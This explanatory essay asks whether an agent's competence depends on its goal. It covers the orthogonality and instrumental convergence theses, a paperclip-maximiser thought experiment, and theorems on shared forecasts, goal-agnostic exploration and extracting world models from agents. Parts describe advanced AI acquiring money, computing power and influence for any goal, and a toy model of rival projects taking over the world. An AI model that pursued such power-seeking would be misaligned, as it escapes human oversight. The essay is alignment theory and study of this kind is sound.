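# Shared world models and convergent subgoals as sources of competence for almost any goal

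## What is the claim that competence does not depend on the goal?

In philosophy and computer science, an agent is anything, such as a person, a firm or a chess program, that chooses actions to bring about some outcome. Agents differ in what they pursue and in how good they are at getting it, and according to one argument, these two differences have little to do with each other. On this view, an agent's competence comes mostly from its ability to predict the world and to acquire money, computing power, influence and other means that serve almost any goal. An agent that only wants to make paperclips should therefore pursue that goal about as efficiently as another agent works on curing malaria.

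The people who developed the argument were mostly thinking about advanced AI, and they consider it important. If a pointless or vicious goal made a machine less competent, the world would have some natural protection against machines with such goals. That protection is missing if goals make little difference to competence, but a machine with kind goals would also be at no disadvantage against its rivals.

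### The terms, on a trip to the shops

*What's General-Purpose Search* (johnswentworth, 2022) uses a trip to the grocery shop to show how people plan, and the same example can introduce the vocabulary. Suppose a woman wants groceries before the weekend. Her *objective*, or final goal, is what she pursues for its own sake. For simplicity, we can treat getting groceries as her objective, although it is really a means to eating. Theorists often write an objective as a utility function or reward function, which assigns higher numbers to better outcomes. Her *world model* is whatever in her predicts what will happen next, given the current situation and her actions. She uses it to predict that the shop will shut at nine, that the station road will jam at half past five and that frozen peas will thaw in a warm car.

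Her *planner* is the process that uses the world model and the objective to choose actions. According to johnswentworth, people plan such trips mostly by attending to constraints. The town has a dozen shops but she has few free hours in the week, so she picks the hour first and then a shop that fits it. Frozen food has to go straight home, so she shops at the end of the day. After a few months she stops planning and just drives to the shop after work every Thursday. She now has a *policy*, a rule that maps situations to actions. She also needs petrol in the tank, money in her account and a free evening. Each of these is a *convergent subgoal*, an intermediate aim that helps with many different final goals.

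Now suppose she wants to see a film instead. She has to look up what is showing, but nearly everything else carries over. The traffic is the same, it is still best to set the time first, and she still needs petrol, money and a free evening. Only her Thursday policy stops working, because turning left takes her to the groceries. Unlike knowledge of the roads, a habit has its goal built in, so how much of an agent's competence survives a change of goal depends partly on the form that competence takes.

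### The argument in five steps

Put generally, the argument runs as follows.

1. Achieving a goal is mostly a matter of prediction, that is, of knowing which actions would lead to which results.
2. Much of the remaining work consists in acquiring means, such as money, computing power and the cooperation of others.
3. An agent can reuse both its predictions and its means for other goals.
4. What remains specific to any one goal is therefore small.
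5. So an agent's efficiency varies little from one physical-world goal to another.

A physical-world goal is one about how things turn out in the material world, such as how many paperclips exist or how many people have malaria.

The argument depends on quantities it does not specify. The words "mostly" and "much" in its first two steps describe a typical goal, so a particular goal could still have a large remainder. Skill at one kind of prediction also does not necessarily transfer to another. A person can be excellent at forecasting traffic and useless at forecasting how a protein folds.

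The steps combine points that several writers made separately. The point about means goes back to *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008), which argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", tendencies that show up unless something counteracts them. In a conference talk on the paper, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), Omohundro defined an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal, and added that he did not care what the goal was. Space, time, free energy and matter help with almost any goal. His running example was a robot whose only goal is to win at chess. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) explained that even this modest goal calls for computing power to run the robot's algorithms and money for chess books and tutors.

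The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis and the instrumental convergence thesis. The orthogonality thesis, as stated in *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012), is that nearly any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with nearly any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is that certain intermediate aims raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. By intelligence, Bostrom meant general skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. This definition makes intelligence neutral between goals, but it does not settle the factual question that matters here, which is how much of an agent's success at a given goal comes from such general skill.

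Two 2022 posts on the online forum LessWrong discuss why general competence is possible, rather than what intelligent agents would want. johnswentworth argued that the shortcuts that make planning fast depend far more on the environment than on the objective. In *Instrumental convergence is what makes general intelligence possible*, tailcalled (2022) attributed general intelligence to subtasks that many real problems share, such as earning money.

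### The paperclip offer

*Orthogonality Thesis*, an Arbital reference page by AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and his co-editors, opens with a thought experiment. Aliens come to Earth and credibly promise a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip that people make. Nobody would find this intellectually baffling. People would ask how many paperclips a given policy would yield and how to find a policy with a high yield, and they would use the metallurgy, logistics and finance they already have to answer these questions. They would also keep growing food, because workers need to eat to keep making paperclips.

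An agent might ask the same two questions without being paid, because it wants paperclips. The answers would be the same, and finding them would take the same knowledge. Yudkowsky and his co-editors distinguish a weak and a strong form of orthogonality. The weak form is that, since making paperclips is a tractable problem, some possible agent pursues it. The strong form is that such an agent need not be twisted, inefficient or blind to anything about itself, and that the only difficulty it involves is that of making paperclips. If *U* is any rule for scoring outcomes, an agent that values *U* for its own sake can raise *U* at least as well as you could if somebody paid you enough.

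The strong form of the orthogonality thesis could turn out false. Suppose that any sufficiently intelligent agent would notice that paperclips are pointless and stop making them, unless some defect kept it from reflecting. Then a paperclip maximiser would have to be somewhat less intelligent to keep its goal, while a mind that made paperclips for pay would not need the defect and could be far more intelligent. The Arbital page rules out saving the thesis by counting this defect as part of the goal's difficulty, because the difficulty of *U* includes only the search for outward actions that bring about *U*. If an agent with an odd goal had special trouble keeping that goal, or building a successor that shared it, that would be evidence against strong orthogonality.

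Both forms concern what is possible somewhere in the space of designs, and some goals may be hard to give to a particular design. Yudkowsky and his co-editors mention AIXI-tl, a theoretical agent whose goals can only be functions of its own sensory input, such as a reward signal. It would be hard to give it a goal about diamonds in the outside world. Bostrom adds that orthogonality does not imply that giving a superintelligent agent a chosen goal would be easy in practice.

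Strong orthogonality compares two agents that pursue the *same* goal, one for payment and one for its own sake. It would still hold if curing malaria were a thousand times harder than making paperclips, as long as an agent that valued the cure for its own sake found the task no harder than a well-paid human would. The further claim that efficiency varies little *between* goals depends on the premises about shared prediction and shared means.

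The Arbital page partly supports this claim by arguing that an agent can do science well without valuing science in itself. An objector might expect a paperclip maximiser to fall behind in science because it has no curiosity, and so would study paperclips and neglect electromagnetism. But the objector evidently believes that studying electromagnetism would eventually lead to more paperclips. An agent that foresees consequences as well as the objector does will see this too, and will study electromagnetism in order to make more paperclips. This is a good reply to the objection about curiosity, but it assumes that the agent already foresees the value of research as well as its critics do. How hard it is to produce such foresight, and whether it is about equally hard for every goal, are separate questions.

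### Goals that the claim leaves out

Some goals are beyond anyone's ability, however much they are paid. For example, the hash function SHA-512 turns any digital file into a string of 512 bits, and changing a single bit of the file scrambles the whole string. Suppose the goal is to make the hash of the universe's complete quantum state equal zero as often as possible. People would have to know the state of everything, and even then they could only learn how an action changes the hash by computing it. An accurate model of the weather, prices and human behavior would not help them choose between actions. Ordinary goals are different because coarse knowledge helps. Someone who knows roughly how a factory works knows roughly how to get more paperclips out of it.

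The claim leaves out contradictory goals, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd, because nobody can achieve them. It also leaves out goals that prescribe how the agent must think as well as what it must bring about, such as making paperclips for some ultimate reason other than valuing paperclips. Stuart Armstrong, in *General purpose intelligence*, sets aside goals that are too cumbersome for any working mind, such as one whose description takes up five planets' worth of material, or one that takes the agent five years to check each time it consults it. Bostrom also makes exceptions for very simple systems, which may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and for minds that badly want to be stupid, which may not stay intelligent for long.

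A commenter on Arbital complained that defenders of orthogonality can switch between a version that is true but useless and one that is useful but implausible. If the exclusions leave only the goals that powerful agents can have, the thesis is a tautology. The aliens' offer partly answers this complaint because it provides a test that does not mention the agent whose existence is in question. The test is whether people, or a much more intelligent version of them, could make progress on the goal for pay. They could with paperclips but not with the hash. For goals in between, the answer is a matter of degree, so an agent can be competent at one goal and nearly helpless at another without violating orthogonality.

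### Measuring efficiency

*Efficiency* here means how well an agent achieves an objective for a given amount of data, computation and other resources. Paul Christiano (2015), an AI alignment researcher, objected that 99% confidence in orthogonality was far too high if the thesis was about efficiency. In reply, Yudkowsky suggested in December 2015 a standard for how equal two agents must be before their goals can be said to make no difference. He asked whether they could agree that the thesis would be true if a paperclip maximiser could exist that was, say, 95% as cognitively efficient as any other agent with equivalent resources, and about 100% as technologically sophisticated.

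Christiano replied that he had assumed a stricter standard, in which the ratio of efficiencies approaches 1 as the agents become more sophisticated. He thought 99% confidence was too high even if one allowed 50% efficiency, because of how agents might have to be organised internally. The gap between the two standards matters less than one might expect. In his toy model, two projects race and the more productive one takes over the world. If luck alone commonly makes a project twice or half as productive as the typical one, a project with a 5% handicap still wins about 48% of the time. Christiano called such a loss regrettable but far from catastrophic, although it grows if there are more competitors or if luck evens out over a long contest. He preferred the stricter standard because people easily persuade themselves by sloppy argument that one approach is 10% as effective as another when the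 true figure is 0.0001%.

There is no common unit for paperclips and malaria cases, so a comparison between goals has to go by what it costs to reach a comparable standard at each, say that of the best human organisations. Write the total cost of competence at a goal *g* as

C(*g*) = S + s(*g*)

where S is the shared cost, which buys whatever would serve other goals too, and s(*g*) is the *goal-specific cost*, the learning, computation or material that the agent needs for *g* and could not reuse. Two invented cases show what the claim comes to. The units are arbitrary, and the last column gives the lowest total as a percentage of the highest, for comparison with the 95% yardstick.

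| Invented case | Shared cost | Goal-specific costs | Total costs | Lowest total ÷ highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large shared cost | 95 | 3 to 8 | 98 to 103 | 95% |
| Small shared cost | 20 | 3 to 60 | 23 to 80 | 29% |

With the large shared cost, the totals differ by about 5%, which just meets the yardstick. The most demanding goal has a goal-specific cost nearly three times that of the least demanding, but that difference is small compared with the 95 units that every goal requires. With the small shared cost, the most demanding goal costs about 3.5 times as much as the least demanding, so the claim that competence does not depend on the goal is false. A larger shared cost could make the claim true even for goal-specific costs that run from 3 to 60, but it would have to be at least 1,080.

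The formula is cruder than it looks, because what counts as shared or specific depends on which goals are compared. Chemistry is shared when all the goals involve making things, but it becomes specific to those goals once the comparison includes one that has no use for it.

The comparison also depends on whether an agent has already put in the effort that all goals share. Omohundro observed that an efficiency improvement takes effort once, to discover and put in place, and then yields benefits for as long as the system lasts. A large shared effort can therefore be a good investment. But an agent that has already made it needs only the goal-specific effort when it takes up a new goal. In the first invented case, that is 3 units for one goal and 8 for another, a ratio of 2.7, even though the totals from scratch are nearly equal. The phrase "about as efficiently" can thus be accurate for building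 an agent from scratch for either goal, but wrong for giving an existing agent a new goal.

Nobody has measured S or s(*g*) in units like these, so we can only judge from indirect evidence which of the two invented cases is closer to the truth. The first evidence to consider is how much of what an agent learns about the world remains useful after its objective changes.

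## Why can one set of predictions serve many objectives?

Decision theory has a standard formula for choosing between actions with uncertain results. For each action, you multiply the probability of every possible outcome by how good that outcome would be, and add up the products. The total is the action's expected utility:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

The sum runs over the possible outcomes *o*. P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of outcome *o* if the agent takes action *a*, and U(*o*) is the utility of that outcome. The agent takes the action with the highest total. The probabilities come from its world model and the utilities from its objective, so only U depends on the goal. An agent that changes its goal can replace U and keep every P.

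### One forecast table for three goals

Suppose a gate drains a riverside meadow, and its keeper has worked out what each setting is likely to do by spring.

| Gate | Meadow flooded | Meadow damp | Meadow dry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Half open | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| Shut | 70% | 20% | 10% |

A farmer who wants to plough gives a dry meadow 10 points, a damp one 6 and a flooded one 0. His expected score is 0.3 × 6 + 0.6 × 10 = 7.8 with the gate open, 5.0 with it half open and 2.2 with it shut, so he wants it open. A birdwatcher who hopes for ducks gives a flooded meadow 10 points, a damp one 4 and a dry one 0. Her expected scores are 2.2, 5.0 and 7.8, so she wants the gate shut. A botanist whose orchids grow only in damp ground gives a damp meadow 10 points and the others 0, which makes the expected scores 3, 5 and 2, and so wants the gate half open. The three can agree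 on all nine percentages and still want different gate positions.

The table has to distinguish the outcomes that a goal depends on. This one doesn't record water temperature, so it is useless to an angler who cares about that. The probabilities also have to be the same whoever is acting. If the farmer would reopen a gate that the birdwatcher had shut, then shutting it leads to a flood less often for the birdwatcher than for the farmer. Other people's reactions to a goal can therefore make the probabilities, the first factor, depend on that goal.

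### When is one source of information better for every goal?

The forecast was given in the keeper's table, but an agent usually has to decide what to find out. It would help if information that is better for one goal were always better for the rest. In two papers from 1951 and 1953, the statistician David Blackwell worked out when this is true.

An information source, in Blackwell's sense, is anything that produces signals whose probabilities depend on the state of the world, such as a thermometer or a medical test. One source is a *garbling* of another if you could reproduce its signals by adding noise to the other's signals, without looking at the world again. For example, if a bad telephone line turns one frost forecast in ten into its opposite, the forecasts heard over it are a garbling of the same forecasts heard over a good line.

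By Blackwell's theorem, one source of information is at least as good as another for every decision problem exactly when the second is a garbling of the first. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives a version in which "every decision problem" covers any prior beliefs the decision-maker has and any way of scoring the results.

Half of the theorem is easy. A woman with the good telephone line could roll a ten-sided die and reverse the message whenever she rolled a one. She would then do as well as someone with the bad line, so the good line cannot be worse for her, whatever she wants. The other half is more surprising. If the second source is not a garbling of the first, the second is strictly better for some goal. The proof in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) collects all the patterns of behavior that the first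 source makes possible, where a pattern gives the probability of each action in each state of the world. If the second source allows a pattern outside this collection, a flat surface can separate that pattern from the collection. The coefficients of the surface define a decision problem in which the second source is better.

In most pairs of sources, neither is a garbling of the other. Suppose tomorrow is equally likely to be frosty, mild or hot. One weather service reports only whether there will be frost, another reports only whether it will be hot, and both are always right. A fruit grower wants to cover her trees if there will be frost and leave them uncovered otherwise. With the frost service she always makes the right choice. With the heat service she is right on hot days but only half the time on other days, because frost and mild weather are then equally likely. She is therefore right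 two thirds of the time, which she could also achieve by never covering the trees, so the heat service doesn't help her. For the same reason, the frost service doesn't help an ice-cream seller who wants to stock up only for hot days, while the heat service tells him all he needs to know.

The two services are equally informative by the usual measure, at about 0.92 bits a day. *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell order* (2017) explains that the amount of information a source preserves is not enough to rank it, because a decision depends on how much of that information is relevant to the given utility function.

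This complicates the first step of the argument for goal-independent competence, which treats prediction as a single ability. An agent with both services is at least as well off as with either one alone, whatever its goal, because ignoring one service is a way of garbling the pair. But if the agent has room for only one, the right choice depends on its goal. A world model is therefore most widely reusable when the agent can predict far more than any one goal requires.

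### Forecasts for goals that nobody has chosen yet

Forecasters learn from limited data and make mistakes, and a mistake that barely matters for one purpose can be disastrous for another. Suppose it rains on half of all days. On 95 days out of 100, a forecaster gives a 51% chance of rain before a dry day and 49% before a wet one. On the other five days, he is certain and right. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the average squared difference between the forecast and the result, with rain counted as 1 and no rain as 0. Lower scores are better. His score is 0.247, slightly better than the 0.25 he would get by saying 50% every day. But a walker who takes an umbrella whenever the forecast chance of rain is above 50% makes the wrong choice on 95 days out of 100.

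Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues proved in *U-Calibration* (2023) that optimising forecasts for a single score cannot guarantee low regret for every user. A user's regret is how much less total utility she gets than if the forecaster had announced the long-run frequency of rain every day.

The older remedy is calibration, which means that it rains on about 30% of the days when the forecaster says 30%. With calibrated forecasts, every user's regret grows more slowly than the number of days, *T*, so her average regret per day shrinks towards zero. But forecasts become calibrated slowly. The method that Kleinberg and his colleagues cite has a worst-case error that grows as *T*^(2/3), and Qiao and Valiant proved in 2021 that no method's worst-case error can grow more slowly than about *T*^0.528.

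Kleinberg and colleagues replaced calibration with a weaker requirement, U-calibration, which directly limits the regret of the worst-served user. Over *T* days, their algorithm keeps that regret to about √*T*, the same rate as for a single known goal. For a million days, ignoring constants, √*T* is 1,000 and *T*^(2/3) is 10,000. One sequence of forecasts serves every user with bounded utilities who treats the forecasts as correct and chooses what is best for her.

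The guarantee is relative to a low benchmark, a forecaster that always announces the long-run frequency. It also weakens as the number of possible outcomes grows. For *K* outcomes, the bound is *K*√*T*, and it holds in a slightly weaker sense. With 1,000 outcomes and ignoring constants, the bound is uninformative for about the first million rounds because *K*√*T* is larger than *T*.

Forecasts can also use what the forecaster knows about each case. *Omnipredictors* (Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a classifier that estimates whether a person has an infectious disease. A mistake does a different amount of harm when deciding whether she may go for a stroll than when deciding whether she may work in a nursing home. In machine learning, a loss function expresses how bad each mistake is. It is a utility function with the sign reversed, and practitioners usually train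 a separate classifier for each loss function.

Two examples in the paper show why one classifier cannot always replace another. In the first, a quantity is 0 with probability 0.4 and is otherwise uniformly distributed between 0.8 and 1. The best guess under squared error is the mean, 0.54 (the paper prints 0.45, apparently a slip), while the best guess under absolute error is the median, about 0.83. Neither number can be calculated from the other, but both can be calculated from the full distribution.

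In the second example, each case has two measurements, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and the chance of disease is *x*₁/(*x*₁ + *x*₂), so the odds are *x*₁ to *x*₂. If a false alarm is as bad as a missed case, the best rule is to act when *x*₁ is greater than *x*₂. If it is three times as bad, the best rule is to act when *x*₁ is more than three times *x*₂. A doctor who has learned the probability can switch to the second rule by raising her cutoff from 50% to 75%, which she could not do if she had learned only the first rule.

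True probabilities would serve every loss function, but learning them is impossible in general. An *omnipredictor* is a single trained predictor with a weaker guarantee, which covers a chosen family of loss functions. For each loss function in the family, a fixed formula turns the predictor's output into actions without further data. Those actions must do almost as well on that loss function as the best rule in a chosen comparison class.

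Gopalan and colleagues proved that an efficient learner can find such a predictor for all convex loss functions that meet some mild smoothness conditions. A loss function is convex if each further step away from the best action adds at least as much loss as the step before. The learner must beat random guessing whenever some comparison rule does reasonably well. Their method calibrates the predictor both overall and within each of many overlapping groups of cases, which is called multicalibration. They also showed that a multicalibrated predictor may not be an omnipredictor if the loss functions are not convex.

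This generality at first required far more data. According to *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction* (Okoroafor, Kleinberg and Kim, 2025), a 2023 procedure needed data in proportion to 1/*ε*^10 to come within *ε* of the best rule's performance, whereas minimising a single loss takes 1/*ε*². For *ε* = 0.1, that is ten billion against a hundred, ignoring constants. The 2025 paper gives algorithms that serve an even broader family of loss functions with almost the same amount of data as a single loss needs. The resulting predictor is randomised, and evaluating it means sampling many simple rules.

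Early methods seem to have needed so much data because of how they worked, not because they aimed to serve many goals. Gibbs and Tibshirani (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses*, proved that multicalibration is strictly harder than omniprediction, so any method that goes through multicalibration uses more data than necessary. They also gave a more direct, non-randomized algorithm for losses that reward honest probabilities.

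These results support the idea that predictions can be shared, but they concern events that the user does not influence. Taking an umbrella, for example, has no effect on the rain. The first factor in the expected utility formula is the probability of an outcome *given an action*, which an agent generally has to learn by trying actions.

### Exploring before the goal is known

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by acting and receiving rewards. Theorists usually describe the agent's environment as a Markov decision process. The agent is always in one of *n* states, such as the rooms of a building. At each step, it chooses one of *A* actions and moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on its present state, its action and perhaps the time. An episode lasts *H* steps. A world model has to capture these transition probabilities. The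 objective is the reward function, which gives a number for each action in each state.

*Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) studies how much an agent must explore to prepare for any reward function. The agent first explores without rewards. It then receives a reward function and, without exploring further, must find a policy whose total reward is within *ε* of the best possible.

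The algorithm begins with artificial goals, one for each state and step, that reward the agent only for being in that state at that step. An existing learning method finds policies that reach each state as often as possible. The agent collects data by following randomly chosen policies from this set, and estimates the transition probabilities by counting the transitions it observes. It can ignore states that every policy is very unlikely to reach, because they hardly affect the total reward. Any standard planning method can then use the estimated probabilities to compute a policy for any reward function.

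For one known reward function, an agent needs about *nAH*²/*ε*² episodes in the worst case, ignoring constants and logarithms. Jin and colleagues proved that an agent needs at least about *n*²*AH*²/*ε*² episodes to be ready for every reward function. Their algorithm's leading term is *n*²*AH*⁵/*ε*², which matches this lower bound except in the power of *H*. Preparing for every reward function therefore takes about *n* times as many episodes as preparing for one.

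The extra factor arises because an agent with one goal needs only one number for each action in each state, the average value of the resulting states. An agent that must be able to pursue any goal needs the separate probabilities of all *n* possible next states, because an error in any one of them would matter for some reward function.

However, an agent does not need to prepare for every possible goal. *Task-agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and Singla, 2020) considers a fixed list of *M* goals that the agent does not see while exploring. The algorithm explores with all rewards set to zero and a bonus for rarely tried actions, so the agent keeps heading for less familiar parts of the environment. Afterwards, it goes through the recorded episodes again for each goal, with that goal's rewards filled in. The algorithm never builds an explicit table of transition probabilities,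 but this does not settle whether an agent that can serve many goals must contain a world model in some form.

Zhang and colleagues proved that the data required grows only with the logarithm of *M*. The agent's chance of failing at each goal has to be about *M* times smaller for it to succeed at all *M* goals, which takes only about log *M* times as much data. The table shows what the bounds imply for an environment with 1,000 states and a list of 1,000 goals.

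| What the agent must be ready for | Data compared with one known goal | With 1,000 states and 1,000 goals |
|---|---|---|
| *M* goals, each learned from scratch | *M* times | 1,000 times |
| *M* fixed goals, sharing the data | about log *M* times | about 7 times |
| Every possible goal | about *n* times | about 1,000 times |

Even the factor of 7 may be too high. In the exact bound, log *M* is added to a second logarithm, which depends on the size of the problem and the permitted chance of failure. With ten actions, ten steps per episode, a few trillion episodes and a 1% chance of failure, that second logarithm is about 45. A thousand goals add 6.9, so the bound rises by only about 15%.

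*Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) shows how the last two rows of the table are related. The extra factor in its lower bound is the smaller of log *M* and *n*, where *M* is the number of goals and *n* is the number of states. With 1,000 states, log *M* is the smaller of the two until there are about 10^434 goals. Preparing for every goal is demanding because there are far more possible goals than anybody could list.

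The lower data requirement holds only if the list of goals is fixed independently of the data. If an opponent can inspect what the agent has learned and then choose a goal that exploits its errors, the higher requirement applies.

The bound of Zhang and colleagues contains *H*⁵, well above the best figure for a single goal. *Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2023) removed this excess, but only for sufficiently small *ε*. Based on the leftover term that Chen and Zhang list for this result, *ε* would have to be below about 10^–15 in an environment with 1,000 states, ten actions and ten steps, which is more precision than any practical agent needs. Chen and Zhang's algorithm works at any precision, but it must be given all the reward functions before it starts exploring.

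These worst-case bounds all concern the hardest environment of a given size, and most environments have some structure that an agent can exploit. *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* (2022) shows that exploring before the reward is known is no harder than learning with a known reward in linear Markov decision processes, where a limited set of known features determines where actions lead. Structure can also favor an agent with only one goal. If a robot's only goal is in the next room, it can skip the rest of the building. The ratio between the exploration needed to prepare for other goals and the exploration needed for that one goal may then be much larger than the bounds suggest.

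Theory therefore suggests that different goals can share much of the data they require. Going from 1,000 fixed goals to 2,000 raises log *M* from 6.9 to 7.6, so the second thousand goals require at most 10% more exploration.

### The cost of planning

The exploration bounds cover the number of episodes but not the amount of computation. Jin and colleagues assume that a planning method is available and run it again for each reward function. Value iteration, one such method, works backwards from the last step and considers every next state for every action in every state, which takes about *n*²*AH* operations. With 1,000 states, ten actions and ten steps, that is 100 million operations for each goal, and 100 billion for a thousand goals. Computation therefore grows in proportion to the number of goals, even though the amount of data needed hardly grows.

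A computer can do 100 billion operations quickly, but a world with 1,000 states is very small. A hundred light switches have 2^100 possible settings, or about 10^30. No agent could check that many states, so agents in realistic environments have to find good plans without checking every one. Even with perfect predictions, this can be much harder for some goals than for others.

The hash function SHA-512 is again an extreme case. Anyone who has the algorithm can predict the hash of any file exactly, so the world model is complete. Finding a file whose hash begins with a zero bit takes about two attempts. Finding one whose hash consists of 512 zero bits would take about 2^512 attempts by trying files one after another, and nobody knows a practical shortcut. Both goals rely on the same predictions, but planning for the second takes about 2^511 times as many attempts.

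Ordinary goals are much less extreme, and planning for one may help with another. If johnswentworth is right that the shortcuts people use in planning depend mostly on the environment, some of the work of planning is also shared between goals. The theorems on prediction and exploration don't settle whether he is right, because they assume that a planner already exists.

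## Must an agent that can pursue many goals have a model of the world?

"Intelligence without representation", a 1991 paper by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, argues that the world is its own best model. In his view, a machine can produce every kind of intelligent behavior by sensing and reacting in a continuous loop, without learning an explicit representation of its surroundings. Engineers have since built *model-free* agents, which have no explicit world model, and some handle a wide range of tasks. If Brooks is right, a shared world model cannot be the source of an agent's competence at many goals, because the agent could do without one.

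*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if an agent is competent at a sufficiently varied set of goals, someone who can observe only its choices could work out how its environment behaves. This suggests that such an agent must have a world model, which the paper defines as a set of approximately correct transition probabilities. Other researchers use the term more loosely, and according to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), it also covers video generators and learned simulators. One can even regard a policy as implicitly containing a model, an idea that the 2025 theorem makes precise.

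### The theorem

The environment is a finite Markov decision process without rewards, and the agent always sees which state it is in. The transition probabilities never change, the agent has at least two actions, and it can get from any state to any other.

The simplest goals are to reach one of a set of states or to take a certain action, whether now, at the next step or eventually. A longer goal is a sequence of such subgoals, and the number of subgoals, *n*, is its *depth*. A goal can also include alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot's goal might be either to carry out a series of repairs on a broken machine or to find an engineer and alert her.

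The agent is a policy that takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action, with no randomness. Its *failure rate*, *δ*, measures how far it falls short of the best possible agent. If the best agent would achieve a goal 40% of the time, an agent with *δ* = 0.25 must achieve it at least 30% of the time. The theorem assumes that the agent meets this standard for every goal up to depth *n*. For each transition probability *P*, the policy then determines an estimate *P̂* that satisfies

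|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)) )

The table gives the largest possible error for a transition that happens half the time.

| Depth *n* | Failure rate *δ* | Largest error when *P* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.71 |
| 101 | 0 | 0.07 |
| 101 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| 10,001 | 0.99 | 0.07 |

The bound for depth 2 is useless, because a guess of 0.5 for an unknown probability is never off by more than 0.5. At depth 101, even an agent that succeeds only half as often as the best one must have a policy that determines the probability to within 0.10. The last row shows that depth can make up for a very high failure rate, since an agent that achieves only 1% of the best possible success rate at depth 10,001 would still have to encode an accurate model.

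### How an either-or goal exposes a prediction

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a robot has to push a sticky door, which opens on 30% of pushes. An observer who doesn't know this figure tells the robot to flash a red or green light and then push the door ten times. If the robot flashes red, it achieves the goal if the door opens *at most k* times. If it flashes green, the door must open *more than k* times. The robot therefore commits to one alternative before it pushes the door.

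After each push, the robot has to return to the door. It can always do so eventually, because every state is reachable and the goal has no deadline. The rest of the building therefore has no effect on its chance of success, which depends only on how often the door opens. The best robot chooses the likelier alternative:

| *k* | Chance of at most *k* openings | Chance of more than *k* openings | Best light |
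|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 97% | Green |
| 1 | 15% | 85% | Green |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | Green |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | Red |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | Red |

The observer raises *k* one step at a time and watches for the change from green to red. The change happens at *k* = 3, the median number of openings, so the observer estimates the probability as 3/10.

A less competent robot may switch slightly too early or too late. With *δ* = 0.5, it may choose the worse alternative only if that alternative is at least half as likely to succeed as the better one. This is true at *k* = 2 and *k* = 3, but not at *k* = 1 or *k* = 4. The robot must therefore switch at 2, 3 or 4, which gives an estimate of 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4.

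A goal with ten pushes has depth 21, because each push takes two subgoals (getting to the door and pushing, then the result) and the light takes one more. Depth 101 therefore allows 50 pushes. At that depth, a perfect agent's error is at most 1/50, or 0.02, which is less than the bound of 0.07, because the median number of openings is never more than one away from the average.

The proof only requires the agent to be good at about *n* bets for each transition, not at every conceivable goal. The agent can also remain ignorant of rare events. If a transition has a probability of 0.001, the bound at depth 101 allows an error of about 0.0045 even for a perfect agent, which is more than four times the probability.

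### Agents with only immediate goals

Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent whose goals all concern the very next step needs no world model. Such an agent has to know which action is most likely to bring about a given result, but not how likely the result is. For example, a robot that always presses the left button to light a lamp does as well as it can whether the left and right buttons work 90% and 80% of the time, 9% and 8% of the time, or equally often.

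The proof uses this last possibility. Any policy for an agent with only immediate goals would be optimal in an environment where every action has the same effects, whatever the probabilities of those effects. No method can therefore put limits on the probabilities by examining the policy. The bets about the door are different because they compare the chance that one action succeeds with the chance that the *same* action fails.

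### The experiment

To test the extraction method, Richens and colleagues generated a random environment with 20 states and five actions, where each action in each state has at most five possible results. They trained agents on random walks of 500 to 10,000 steps, with ten agents for each length. They then gave the agents a simplified set of either-or goals and compared the resulting estimates with the true probabilities. The table gives the average error for some of the combinations they tried.

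| Training steps | Goals up to depth 10 | Up to depth 50 | Up to depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely at some of the goals, so its worst failure rate was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing. The method still gave fairly accurate estimates for well-trained agents, whose *average* failure rate was low.

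Increasing the depth beyond 50 hardly improved the estimates. Most of the remaining error probably comes from the agents' limited experience. In 10,000 steps, an agent tries each of the 100 state-action pairs about 100 times on average, and an estimate of a probability of 0.2 from 100 tries is typically off by about 0.03.

The experiment is weak evidence against Brooks, however, because each agent built an explicit model from its random walk and used it to plan. The experiment is a useful check that the method can recover a model known to be there, but it doesn't show that an agent without an explicit model would have learned one.

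### Random choices and hidden states

The original theorem doesn't cover a robot that tries to avoid learning the odds by choosing at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that randomise, provided their failure rate is below one half. If the permitted failure rate is one half or more, a robot could flip a coin to choose between the lights. It would pick the better alternative half the time, and so would succeed at least half as often as the best robot while knowing nothing about the door. For failure rates below one half, the bound is somewhat weaker than in the original theorem. With 50 attempts, *P* = 0.5 and *δ* = 0, it is about 0.11 instead of 0.07.

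Cifuentes also showed that simpler choices are enough. The original goals include every order in which the openings and failures could come, but he needed to compare only two sequences at a time. For example, if a door opens on 30% of pushes, the robot prefers a goal of three failures in a row, which has a chance of 0.7³, or about 34%, to a goal of one opening in a single push. If the alternative is four failures, with a chance of 24%, it prefers the opening. These two choices alone put the probability between 0.276 and 0.318.

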